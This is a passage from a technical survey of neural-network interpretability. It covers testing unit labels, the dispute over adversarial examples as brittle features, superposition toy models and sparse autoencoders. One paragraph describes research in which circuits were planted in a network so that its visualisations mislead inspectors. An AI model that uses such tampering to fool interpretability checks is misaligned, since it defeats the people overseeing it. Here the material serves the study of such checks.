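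Robert Geirhos, Roland Zimmermann and colleagues exploited this gap in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023). They built small circuits into a network to treat optimised pictures differently from natural ones. The network behaved normally on photographs, but activation maximisation produced pictures that the researchers had chosen, unrelated to the unit's normal behaviour. This requires deliberate tampering, so it does not mean that ordinary visualisations are arbitrary. However, the researchers also found that unmodified networks process optimised pictures very differently from photographs. An optimised picture can therefore suggest a label, but the label still needs testing on natural images.

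Labels from photographs or text can also fail when the collection changes. The BERT unit whose top sentences were about songs in one collection and dates in another would have passed any check that used only one of them. Some labels do still hold in a new collection. Bau and colleagues found an aeroplane unit in VGG-16, although the network had been trained only on scene labels such as runway and hangar, never "aeroplane". They then tested the unit on ImageNet, which has different classes and images. Checking whether its peak activation exceeded a threshold separated aeroplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

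### Automated descriptions in 2025 and 2026

Checking labels by hand is slow, so researchers have automated both the descriptions and the tests. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) surveys the methods for image networks. Network dissection is limited to concepts that people have marked in images. Newer methods use language models to write free-form descriptions, often still based on the images that activate the unit most. MAIA, an AI agent, can also generate new images or edit existing ones to test a guess about a unit. One method describes a polysemantic unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". Another divides a unit's range of activation into five parts and describes each one separately, which could capture the changes between medium and strong responses that Goh and colleagues noticed.

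Researchers do not agree on how to test such descriptions. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines an evaluation as a function that takes a network's unit, a set of images and a description, and returns a score. It notes that papers use different functions, often without theoretical justification. The choice makes a large difference. Suppose a collection of images includes 1,000 animals, of which 120 are dogs, and 20 of those dogs are poodles. A unit responds to 100 of the images, all of them dogs, including every poodle.

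| Description | Share of the unit's images that fit | Share of fitting images that activate the unit | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 100% | 10% | 0.10 |
| Dog | 100% | 83% | 0.83 |
| Poodle | 20% | 100% | 0.20 |

Suppose a unit responds to dogs. If its label is tested only on images that activate the unit, "animal" fits as well as "dog". Testing only on images that fit the label has a different weakness, which is that "poodle" scores higher than "dog". Rows of top images have the first weakness because they leave out the animals that don't activate the unit.

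*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats describing a unit as machine learning in reverse. The algorithm is given a network and searches for a concept whose labels reproduce the unit's responses, whereas ordinary training searches for a network that reproduces given labels. This parallel makes it possible to derive formal guarantees that a description is faithful and stable. Such guarantees usually cover new data from the same source as the old, so they would not ensure that a "bed" label holds for adversarial images, which come from a different source.

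*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) tests whether a unit's description is right separately from whether the unit is important. Setting a unit to zero can show that the network relies on it, but not that the description is right. If the "bed" unit really detected pillows, removing it would probably still hurt performance on the classes for bedrooms and youth hostels. A description can also be accurate for a unit that the network hardly uses.

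### Checks for a claim about one unit

Someone who wants to claim that a unit detects a concept and that the network uses it for that purpose should at least:

- **Measure the effect of removal for each class**, and compare it with the removal of random directions. Overall accuracy hardly registered the loss of the bed unit.
- **Remove related units together.** One of two redundant snow detectors looks useless if the other one remains.
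- **Look at weak and medium responses**, and at images of the concept that don't activate the unit. The best dog unit in AlexNet missed many dogs.
- **Compare the unit with a combination of units.** In Net2Vec, the combination was usually better.
- **Repeat the test on another collection.** The aeroplane label passed, but the song label in BERT did not.
- **Try adversarial images and written text.** These activated the bed unit without a bed and the finance unit without a piggy bank.

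## Adversarial perturbations as useful but brittle patterns, from 2019

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that photographs contain patterns that people don't notice but that help to predict the label. Training a network only for accuracy doesn't discourage it from using these patterns, and an adversarial perturbation replaces the patterns of one class with those of another. This would explain why an imperceptible change to a photograph of a ski resort can activate a "bed" unit, without assuming that the unit is malfunctioning.

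### Useful and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that takes an image and returns a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. Suppose there are two classes, with labels y = 1 and y = −1. A feature is ρ-useful if it correlates with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, with ρ > 0,

where E is the average over the data. It is γ-robustly useful if some correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation δ of every image:

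E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, with γ > 0.

A feature that is useful but fails this second test is non-robust, or brittle.

As an invented example, take two measurements of cats (y = 1) and dogs (y = −1). The first averages 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Measurement | Accuracy on its own | Usefulness | Usefulness after a change of 0.2 against the label |
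|---|---|---|---|
| First | 84% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Second | 84% | 0.71 | −0.71 |

The two measurements predict the label equally well, so ordinary training does not favor the first. But a change of 0.2 completely reverses the second.

In images, brittle features can arise when many weak signals add up. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, constructed one for a linear classifier that separates trucks from frogs, by summing many image components that were individually brittle and of little use. For illustration, suppose each of 3,072 pixel values is on average 0.02 higher in one class than in the other and varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.25. Classifying by one pixel is right 51.6% of the time, but classifying by the average of all of them is right 98.7% of the time. Shifting every pixel by 0.02, about five brightness levels, reverses the answer. The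 linear explanation from 2014 relies on the same arithmetic, but here the weak signals carry real information about the class.

A feature in this sense is any function of the image, including one that no layer of the network computes. The activation of a unit and the readout along a direction in activation space both count as features. In their experiments, Ilyas and colleagues treat the activations of the last layer before the class scores as the features a network uses.

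### Training on images without the brittle patterns

If brittle patterns in the data cause the vulnerability, removing them should make an ordinarily trained network more robust. Ilyas and colleagues could not edit the patterns directly, so they used an adversarially trained network as a filter:

1. Train a network adversarially on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image x, pick another training image at random as a starting point.
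3. Change the starting image's pixels by gradient descent until its activations in the last hidden layer approximately match those of x.
4. Give the result the label of x.
5. Train a new network on these images in the ordinary way.

Each new image should share with x only what the robust network responds to. Everything else comes from the random starting image and is unrelated to the label. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues built a second dataset the same way, but with an ordinary network in place of the robust one.

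| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy, L2 limit 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, images filtered by the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images filtered by the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The two filtered datasets produced very different robustness under the same kind of training, so the data must play a part in adversarial vulnerability.

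Later attacks reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, measured 12.37% accuracy under AutoAttack with a limit of 4/255. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, found 42.2% at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where adversarial training gave 61.6%. When they used the newly trained network as a filter, the resulting images mostly looked like their random starting images, as they do with an ordinary network. The original filter had apparently left some brittle patterns in the supposedly clean images, and the new network had learned them.

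### Learning from images that all look mislabelled

The other experiment tests whether brittle patterns alone are enough to learn from:

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. Choose a wrong class for each training image, either at random or by always taking the next class on the list.
3. Perturb the image with PGD so that the network assigns it to that class. On CIFAR-10 the L2 limit is 0.5, an average of about two brightness levels per pixel value.
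4. Label the perturbed image with the wrong class.
5. Train a new network on these images only, then test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

Ilyas and colleagues did this with CIFAR-10 and a restricted version of ImageNet that has nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and insects.

| Labels in the training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
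| Correct, unaltered images | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random class, perturbed images | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Next class, perturbed images | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The next-class result is more surprising. Every cat in that training set has the label "deer", and every dog has the label "frog". A person who learned from it would call each new cat a deer and get every test image wrong. The network instead labeled 43.7% of the test images correctly and gave only 16.2% the shifted label. Nothing visible in the training set connects the word "deer" with deer, so the network must have learned the connection from the perturbations. The patterns the attack added to the cats must also occur in unaltered photographs of deer, since they helped the network recognize them.

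Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with perturbations computed on an adversarially trained network, whose predictions they hardly change. This time the new network gave the correct label to 5.8% of test images and the shifted label to 65.5%. It had no strong brittle patterns to learn from, so it learned from the visible content, as a person would.

The experiment also supports the idea that adversarial examples transfer because networks share brittle patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the next-class images and found that the original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from those images.

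### The dispute over bugs and features

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on the paper, with replies. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran each reproduced the relabelling result, although both had been sceptical. The comments were mostly about how to interpret that result.

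One worry was that the perturbations might contain faint traces of robust features. For example, if a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, a perturbation towards "cat" might raise it by 0.1, whatever the picture shows. If the labels are random, the pictures' own values average out, and the added 0.1 still weakly predicts the label. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a linear classifier on robust features only. It reached 23.5% accuracy with the random-class images, where guessing gives 10%, so such traces explain at least part of the result with those images. It reached only 6.8% with the next-class images, because their robust features strongly indicate the wrong class. The 43.7% accuracy with next-class images is therefore better evidence for brittle features than the higher 63.3% with random-class images.

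Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are not perturbed. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, and collected the 18,768 training images it misclassified, each with the wrong label the network had given it. A new network trained only on these reached 49.7%. In another variant, a digit classifier labelled pictures of clothing, and a network trained on those labelled pictures then recognised 91% of handwritten digits. Wallace concluded that the relabelling experiment is a case of distillation, in which one network's labels pass what it has learned on to another network.

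Ilyas and colleagues agreed that something like this happens, but argued that it supports their view, since a network can pass on a useful feature only if it has learned one. Their example was a network that associates green backgrounds with frogs, so it labels a horse on grass as a frog. Green grass is visible, however, so Wallace's result shows that learning from wrong labels does not by itself imply invisible patterns. The argument for invisible patterns depends on the next-class images, where a network that learned from the visible content would give wrong answers.

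Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that carry no useful pattern. Nakkiran's attack minimises

L(f, x, target class) + average of L(fᵢ, x, correct class),

where L is the loss, f is the network under attack and the fᵢ are ten other networks trained on the same task. The first term pushes f towards the wrong class, while the second keeps the other networks right. The table compares this attack with ordinary PGD at a limit of 8/255. The last two columns give the results of training a new network on next-class images made with each attack.

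| Attack | Success against f | Success against a freshly trained network | New network gives correct label | New network gives shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's perturbations exploit peculiarities of one trained network, f. They fool f almost every time, but they do not fool new networks, and new networks trained on them learn nothing about the correct classes. In the PGD row, the new network relied more on the visible content than on the brittle patterns. This qualifies the original result, because it means networks do not always rely more on the brittle patterns.

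Nakkiran also described a task with no brittle features in the data. The images are all black or all white with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 was robust after one pass through the training data, but once it had memorised the wrong labels, changes of 0.01 altered its answer on almost every test image. The memorisation therefore caused the vulnerability.

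In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful features. They had argued that fixing a network's bugs would not be enough, because a bug-free network could still rely on brittle patterns. They also noted that the perturbations that failed to transfer were the ones networks failed to learn from, which supports their account of transfer.

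The formal definition held up less well than the experiments. Goh showed that combining a robust, useful feature with a brittle, useless one produces a feature that meets the definition of useful and brittle, although only the first part is useful and only the second is brittle. Nakkiran considered the definition vacuous because every dataset has brittle features by that definition. Mixtures like Goh's cannot explain the next-class result, because the attack would flip only the useless part and leave the useful part tied to the wrong label.

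### Whether the patterns are useful for anything else

In the 2019 work, a "useful" feature is only one that correlates with the label. Li and colleagues argued that a real feature should also help networks that learn in other ways. They trained networks on filtered CIFAR-10 images using three methods that do not need labels, such as filling in missing parts of an image, and then fitted a linear classifier to what the networks had learned. They compared its accuracy with that of the same method on ordinary images. Training on images with robust features gave at least 79% of the ordinary accuracy under every method, while training on images with brittle features gave as little as 31%.

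Adversarial examples also transferred well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same. Li and colleagues therefore described brittle features as shortcuts that suit one training method. Their finding narrows the 2019 claim but does not refute it, because a shortcut can still predict labels in new photographs.

Crawford and colleagues measured how often ordinary attacks use useful but brittle features and how often they exploit peculiarities of one network. For each adversarial example, they measured how much it changed the average output of four networks with the same design but different starting weights. If the change was less than a tenth of the typical difference between images of the two classes, the example probably exploited a peculiarity, or "bug". On CIFAR-10, 39.6% of successful attacks fell below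 this threshold when perturbations were limited to 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Both kinds of adversarial example therefore exist, and stronger attacks rely almost entirely on patterns that several networks share.

The bugs are fragile. When Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured adversarial examples made with Nakkiran's method, 86% went back to their original label, while ordinary adversarial examples kept the wrong label 95% of the time.

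Brittle patterns also occur outside everyday photographs. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), Mouton, Rabe and colleagues ran the relabelling experiment on five kinds of medical image. On tissue slides with nine classes, a network trained only on perturbed images with random wrong labels reached 59.2% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. Some of this accuracy could come from the traces of robust features that Goh found, since the labels were random.

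They also compared ordinary with adversarially trained networks. On unaltered tissue slides, the ordinary network scored 88.6% and the adversarially trained one 76.1%. On slides degraded by blurring, noise and similar changes, the ordinary network fell to 24.9%, while the adversarially trained one scored 45.8%. The results for retinal scans were similar, but for chest X-rays adversarial training did not help with degraded images. A pattern that helps on images from the same source can thus hurt performance when image quality changes. However, all the images were only 32 by 32 pixels, and brittle patterns may matter more or less at the resolution doctors use.

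### Adversarial training and more readable networks

If adversarial training discourages brittle features, a network trained this way should respond more to things people can see. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues reported in 2018 that the gradients of such networks with respect to the input look more meaningful to people. In an example from Mouton and colleagues, the adversarially trained network's gradient for a kidney scan was concentrated on relevant anatomy and hardly changed when they perturbed the scan. The ordinary network's gradient looked almost like noise and changed markedly.

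Ilyas and colleagues derived this effect for two classes with normal distributions. In the example with cats and dogs, the most accurate linear classifier divides each measurement's average by its variance, which gives weights of (1, 10). It is right 92% of the time, but its gradient points 79 degrees away from the line between the two class averages. In their model, adversarial training replaces each variance s with approximately

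s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4),

where 1/λ grows with the size of the allowed perturbation. This increases small variances proportionally more than large ones. With 1/λ = 0.1, the weights become about (0.84, 0.73). The angle shrinks to 35 degrees, so the gradient points more towards what distinguishes a typical cat from a typical dog, and accuracy falls to 86%.

Ilyas and colleagues made the filtered images by starting from random noise and adjusting it to match an original image's activations in a network. The results looked like the original images when the network was adversarially trained, but not when it was an ordinary network. Two images can therefore look completely different to people and yet produce nearly the same activations in an ordinary network's last hidden layer.

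Robustness can also differ between layers of one network. Engstrom and colleagues measured how far a small perturbation can move a layer's output, relative to the typical distance between its outputs for two images. By this measure, the early layers of AlexNet and VGG, which had no adversarial training, were almost as robust as those of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. More robust layers worked better for style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the style of another picture.

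These tests suggest that adversarial training makes a layer as a whole more closely related to what people see. They provide little evidence about single units, because rotating the layer's axes and adjusting the next layer's weights to match would change neither the matched images nor the gradients.

Making one network robust can help an attacker fool others. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that adversarial examples made with adversarially trained networks transfer better than those made with ordinary ones, and best to other adversarially trained networks. This may be because, as the paper argues, adversarially trained networks have more meaningful visible features in common.

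### Do small perturbations affect people?

In the 2019 account, people can't perceive brittle patterns, but some experiments suggest that people respond slightly to perturbations. In 2018, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues added a layer that imitated the retina to each of several networks, then made perturbations that fooled those networks at once. According to *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), these perturbations lowered people's accuracy by about 10% when they saw the images for only 60 to 70 milliseconds. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues also reported an effect on people in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023).

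A drop in accuracy is weak evidence that people share networks' vulnerability, because any change that makes a picture harder to see would also cause one. Elsayed's result falls far short of the stricter standard in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), under which people are vulnerable as networks are only if a small perturbation can make them see any chosen image as any chosen class, such as a picture of bananas as a crocodile.

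Perturbations designed with adversarially trained networks change people's answers more than those designed with ordinary networks. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) describes an experiment in which people saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine animal categories. Small perturbations designed with ordinary networks had very little effect. With adversarially trained networks and a larger perturbation budget of 30, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. Random guessing among nine options would miss the original 89% of the time, so this figure alone does not show that people saw a different animal. But *L-WISE* (2024) summarises the same line of work as showing that targeted perturbations can make people perceive a chosen category.

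*L-WISE* used perturbations to help people classify photographs of moths and images of skin lesions, by strengthening the correct category in each image. Stronger enhancement significantly changed how often people chose the right answer. It remains unclear whether the perturbations emphasise features already in the picture or add new ones.

These findings fit the idea that robust networks and people rely on some of the same features. They also make the distinction between visible and invisible patterns less sharp. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* argues that even perturbations from standard attacks contain features that people can identify.

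### Patterns without a name

The main implication for interpreting units is that a network may rely on patterns that people have no name for. Suppose a unit responds both to visible beds and to a brittle pattern that is common in photographs of beds. The images that activate it most all show beds, its activations overlap with areas labelled "bed", and removing it lowers accuracy on bedrooms. The label "bed" passes all these tests, although it describes only part of what the unit detects. An adversarial perturbation can then activate the unit by adding only the brittle pattern. This may have happened in the altered photograph of the ski resort, though Bau and colleagues did not test for it.

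Lists of concepts cannot reveal such patterns, because people can only label what they notice. So a unit or direction that matches no concept in Broden may still respond to a pattern that predicts the class.

The relabelling experiment shows that these patterns are enough to learn from, but not how much an ordinary network depends on them. The accuracy lost through adversarial training gives a rough indication. For the medical images, the loss was between 2 and 12 percentage points, though part of that could be due to other effects of the training.

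Ilyas and colleagues also concluded that if a network relies on brittle patterns, methods that make explanations look cleaner, for example by favouring smooth images, hide part of what the network uses. Adversarial training avoids this by changing the network itself, but the more readable explanation then describes the new network rather than the ordinary one.

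## Superposition: more directions with meaning than units, from 2020

Some units respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and car fronts, which could be explained if a network represents more features than it has units. Olah and colleagues raised this possibility in 2020, calling it "superposition", and gave units that respond to both cars and dogs as an example. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained small networks with known features to find out when superposition occurs.

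Superposition revises the 2013 claim about units and directions. It holds that meaning lies in particular directions of activation space, one for each feature, and that these directions can outnumber the units. A layer with n units can have at most n directions at right angles to one another, so if it has more than n features, some of their directions must overlap. An active feature then also changes the readouts of features whose directions overlap with its own, which researchers call interference.

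A layer of 4,096 units has room for many directions that overlap only slightly. Two random directions of length 1 typically have an inner product of about 0.016, and even the closest pair among 32,768 random directions reaches only about 0.1. The total interference grows with the number of features active at once. With 100 active features, it is typically about 0.16 of one feature's full strength, which a later layer can largely filter out. With 4,000, it would be as strong as the feature itself. Superposition therefore works only for sparse features, which are absent from most inputs.

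Units can be polysemantic without superposition. In a rotated local code, every unit responds to several features, but the features' directions are at right angles and do not interfere. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe another case in *Towards Monosemanticity*. Suppose a language model with a single on-off unit must predict the next word from four equally likely features, A to D. Exactly one feature is present at a time, and each makes a different word certain. If the unit switches on only for A, the model must otherwise guess among three words, and its average loss is ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the unit switches on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and its loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the unit with two meanings, but this isn't superposition because no later layer can tell A from B.

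### The toy model

The toy model's input x is a list of n feature values instead of an image. Each value is 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W, written Wᵢ, is the direction of feature i in the m-dimensional activation space, and b is a list of constants. Training minimises the reconstruction loss

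L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. Before the ReLU, the readout of feature i is

‖Wᵢ‖²·xᵢ + Σⱼ ⟨Wᵢ, Wⱼ⟩·xⱼ + bᵢ, with j running over the other features.

The first term is the signal and the second is the interference. Without the ReLU, the best network stores only the m most important features, however sparse they are. The ReLU makes superposition useful because it sets negative readouts to zero, which is the correct output for an absent feature. A negative bᵢ can also push small positive interference below zero, so that the ReLU removes it.

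### Own dimension, shared dimension or none

The simplest case has two features and one dimension. The network can store only the first feature, W = (1, 0), only the second, W = (0, 1), or both in opposite directions, W = (1, −1). In the last case h is x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). These equal the inputs unless both features are active. If x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.2, for example, the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so each is too low by 0.2, the smaller of the two inputs.

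Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is active. Sharing the dimension costs an average squared error of p²/6 per feature. Dropping a feature and always guessing its average value costs p/3 − p²/4. For two equally important features, the total losses are:

| Probability that a feature is active | Drop one feature | Share the dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
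| 10% | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.000033 |

Sharing causes errors only when both features are active, and the probability of this, p², shrinks much faster than p. The break-even point is p = 57%.

The best use of the dimension also depends on the features' relative importance. If one feature is ten times as important as the other, sharing is better only when p is below 16%. Above that, the network does better to represent only the more important one. *Toy Models of Superposition* reports all three outcomes (sharing, only the first feature, only the second) in trained networks, with abrupt switches between them.

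### Five features in two dimensions

When Elhage and colleagues trained the model with two dimensions and five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, the five feature directions formed a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and the other pairs are 144 degrees apart, so if their length is 1, their inner products are 0.309 and −0.809. The table gives the outputs with b = 0 when the active features have a value of 1.

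| Active features | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |

With only feature 1 active, the ReLU removes the two readouts of −0.81, but the neighbours' outputs are still wrong by 0.31. The trained network reduces this error with a slightly negative b, and makes the directions slightly longer to compensate for what b subtracts from the active feature. With features 1 and 3 active, the code fails because the strongest output belongs to feature 2, which is absent. This is rare at p = 5%, where no feature is active 77% of the time, one is active 20%, and two or more are active only 2%.

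The paper also measures what fraction of a dimension each feature gets:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ ⟨Ŵᵢ, Wⱼ⟩²,

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1 and j runs over all features, including i. In the pentagon this is 1/(1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655) = 2/5. A feature in an opposite pair gets 1/2, and a dropped feature gets 0. If one of the five features becomes rarer, its neighbours move towards it. If it becomes rare enough, the network drops it, and the other four form two opposite pairs. Elhage and colleagues warn that this tidy geometry may be partly peculiar to the toy model.

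Looking at one unit of this network can be quite misleading. Suppose that feature 1 lies along the axis of unit 1. The two units then respond to the five features as follows:

| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| 4 | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| 5 | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Unit 1 looks like a detector for feature 1, while unit 2 looks polysemantic because it responds strongly to features 2 and 3. But multiplying W by any rotation O leaves every output unchanged, because (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW. Rotating the pentagon can therefore make unit 2 look like the clean detector without changing what the network does.

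This freedom disappears when the hidden layer has its own ReLU, h = ReLU(Wx). In such networks with ten features and five units, the features lined up with the units. Many units represented one feature each when features were less sparse, and more units represented several as sparsity increased. Some networks had both kinds of unit. This fits the results from AlexNet, where ReLU acts on every unit and rotating the axes reduced the number of concepts that matched an individual axis. The comparison is loose because the hidden ReLU doesn't help this toy network, and the trained network bypasses it where possible, for example by shifting all activations above zero.

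### The three readings of the 2013 claim

Superposition contradicts the most extreme reading of the 2013 paper, that single units carry no meaning. A network can use a unit for just one feature, and doing so is useful when the feature is important or often active.

It also contradicts the claim that units carry no more meaning than random directions, at least for layers with a ReLU. In a layer of 4,096 units with 32,768 random feature directions, another random direction has an inner product of only about 0.07 with the nearest feature. It therefore responds weakly to thousands of features, even if the images that activate it most look alike. In layers without an activation function, the toy model gives units no more meaning than random directions, so "no distinction" is the right description there.

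Superposition supports a stronger form of the weakest reading, that combinations of units also carry meaning. Most features would be specific combinations of units, which researchers would have to find.

### Finding directions with sparse autoencoders

In the toy model, anyone can read the feature directions off W. In a trained network, researchers have only the activations h and must infer the directions from them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of directions dᵢ, usually many more than there are units, and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them:

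fᵢ = ReLU(⟨uᵢ, h − b⟩ + cᵢ)

ĥ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

The learned weights uᵢ and constants b and cᵢ determine how strongly each direction contributes. Training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·Σᵢ fᵢ.

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, an L1 penalty, favours using few directions, and λ sets its strength. The directions have length 1, since the SAE could otherwise avoid the penalty by lengthening every dᵢ and shrinking every fᵢ. In the pentagon, feature 2 produces the activation (0.31, 0.95). Rebuilding this from the two unit axes gives a penalty of 1.26λ, but rebuilding it from the direction of feature 2 gives only λ. The penalty therefore pushes the dictionary towards the features' own directions.

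Researchers also call the dictionary's entries "features", but the loss doesn't guarantee that these entries match features the network represents. The loss doesn't measure how the entries relate to human concepts or to the network's answers, so each relation needs a separate test.

### Learned directions compared with single units

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a small language model with one transformer layer. They used 8 billion activation vectors from its MLP (multilayer perceptron), the part of a transformer layer that applies an activation function to each unit. The MLP had 512 units with ReLUs, and the SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 directions. Most of the analysis concerns an SAE with 4,096 directions.

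One SAE feature responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the text on which the feature is active, and 98% where its activation is high. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. No single unit responds specifically to Arabic script. Only one unit had Arabic among the 20 examples that activated it most, and only in one of them. The unit that correlated best with the feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages. A second model, trained from different random weights, had a very similar Arabic feature (correlation 0.91).

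Bricken and colleagues chose this feature partly because it is easy to test, so they also compared larger samples. One of them rated 162 features and units without knowing which were which. The examples came from the whole range of activation, which avoids the main weakness of top images. The median rating was 12 for features and 0 for units, where 0 meant the rater could not form a guess about the unit. In another test, the language model Claude read a description of each feature or unit and judged which words that feature or unit made more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for units, where guessing would give 50%.

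These results favour learned directions over units, although all the human ratings come from one member of the research team. The dictionary is also incomplete. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP provides. With the dictionary of 131,072 directions, it kept 94.5%.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, independently used the same approach on models with several layers. Where a smaller dictionary had one feature for apostrophes, larger dictionaries had several that respond to apostrophes in different contexts.

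In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to 34 million directions on the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, about 12 million of the 34 million were ever active. These included features for code vulnerabilities, deception and flattery, and setting some of them to chosen values changed the model's output in line with their labels. But the researchers selected successful examples and tuned the strengths by hand. They also expected the model to have orders of magnitude more features than they had found.

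Researchers choose the size of a dictionary, and many of its entries may overlap, so its size does not measure how many features a network has. Gurnee and colleagues (2023) found more direct evidence of superposition by studying how language models recognise compound words. As the survey describes it, single units responded to both a compound and unrelated phrases, while the sum of three units separated one compound almost perfectly from other combinations of its parts. Gurnee and colleagues took this as a sign of superposition, but did not try to show that there were more features than units.

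### Dictionaries for image models

SAEs also find recognisable concepts in image networks, but one direction per concept may not be the best description. According to the survey, Fel and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of dictionary on activations from GoogLeNet, the newer vision model DINOv3 and the image generator SDXL. One kind used single directions, and the other used small blocks, each spanning several dimensions. The blocks described the activations more compactly, and moving the activations within a block changed the generated pictures.

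Detecting a concept is easier than controlling it. Cassano and colleagues (2026), also covered in the survey, tested methods that remove a concept from generated images by giving its SAE features negative values. The features located the concept correctly, but 43% to 61% of the resulting images had visible defects, compared with 1% to 2% without the intervention. Most of the altered activations were outside the generator's normal range. When Cassano and colleagues used the features only to find the affected patches and then replaced those patches, the defect rate of one method fell from 57% to 16%.

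### Whether the dictionary matches the network

An SAE can reduce its loss by learning the wrong directions. Suppose that every word starting with S activates feature 1, that the word "short" also activates feature 2, and that the two directions are at right angles. The penalty for representing "short" with both features is 2λ, while the penalty for using a single direction halfway between them is only 1.41λ. The SAE can therefore lower its penalty by learning a "short" direction that includes the information about S, and the S feature then does not activate on that word. Chanin and colleagues found this problem, which they call absorption, in the language model Gemma 2 2B, where an otherwise accurate feature for words starting with S did not respond to "short". That feature's top examples would all support the label "starts with S", so they would not reveal that it misses "short".

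Larger dictionaries can also split one feature into many. Makelov and colleagues generated activations from two clusters in 100 dimensions and found that a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 directions had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two directions. Finding more and finer features in a larger dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the network represents all of them.

Different training runs can produce different dictionaries, which suggests that a dictionary is not simply a list of the network's features. The amount of difference varies. In an experiment by Leask and colleagues, cited in the survey, 94% of the 3,072 directions in one dictionary had a close match in a second run. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that the features that reappear carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable features mostly respond to rare surface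 details. Their individual directions change between runs, but together they span similar subspaces. A label for one unstable feature may therefore not apply in the next run, even if both dictionaries capture the same information.

### Random controls

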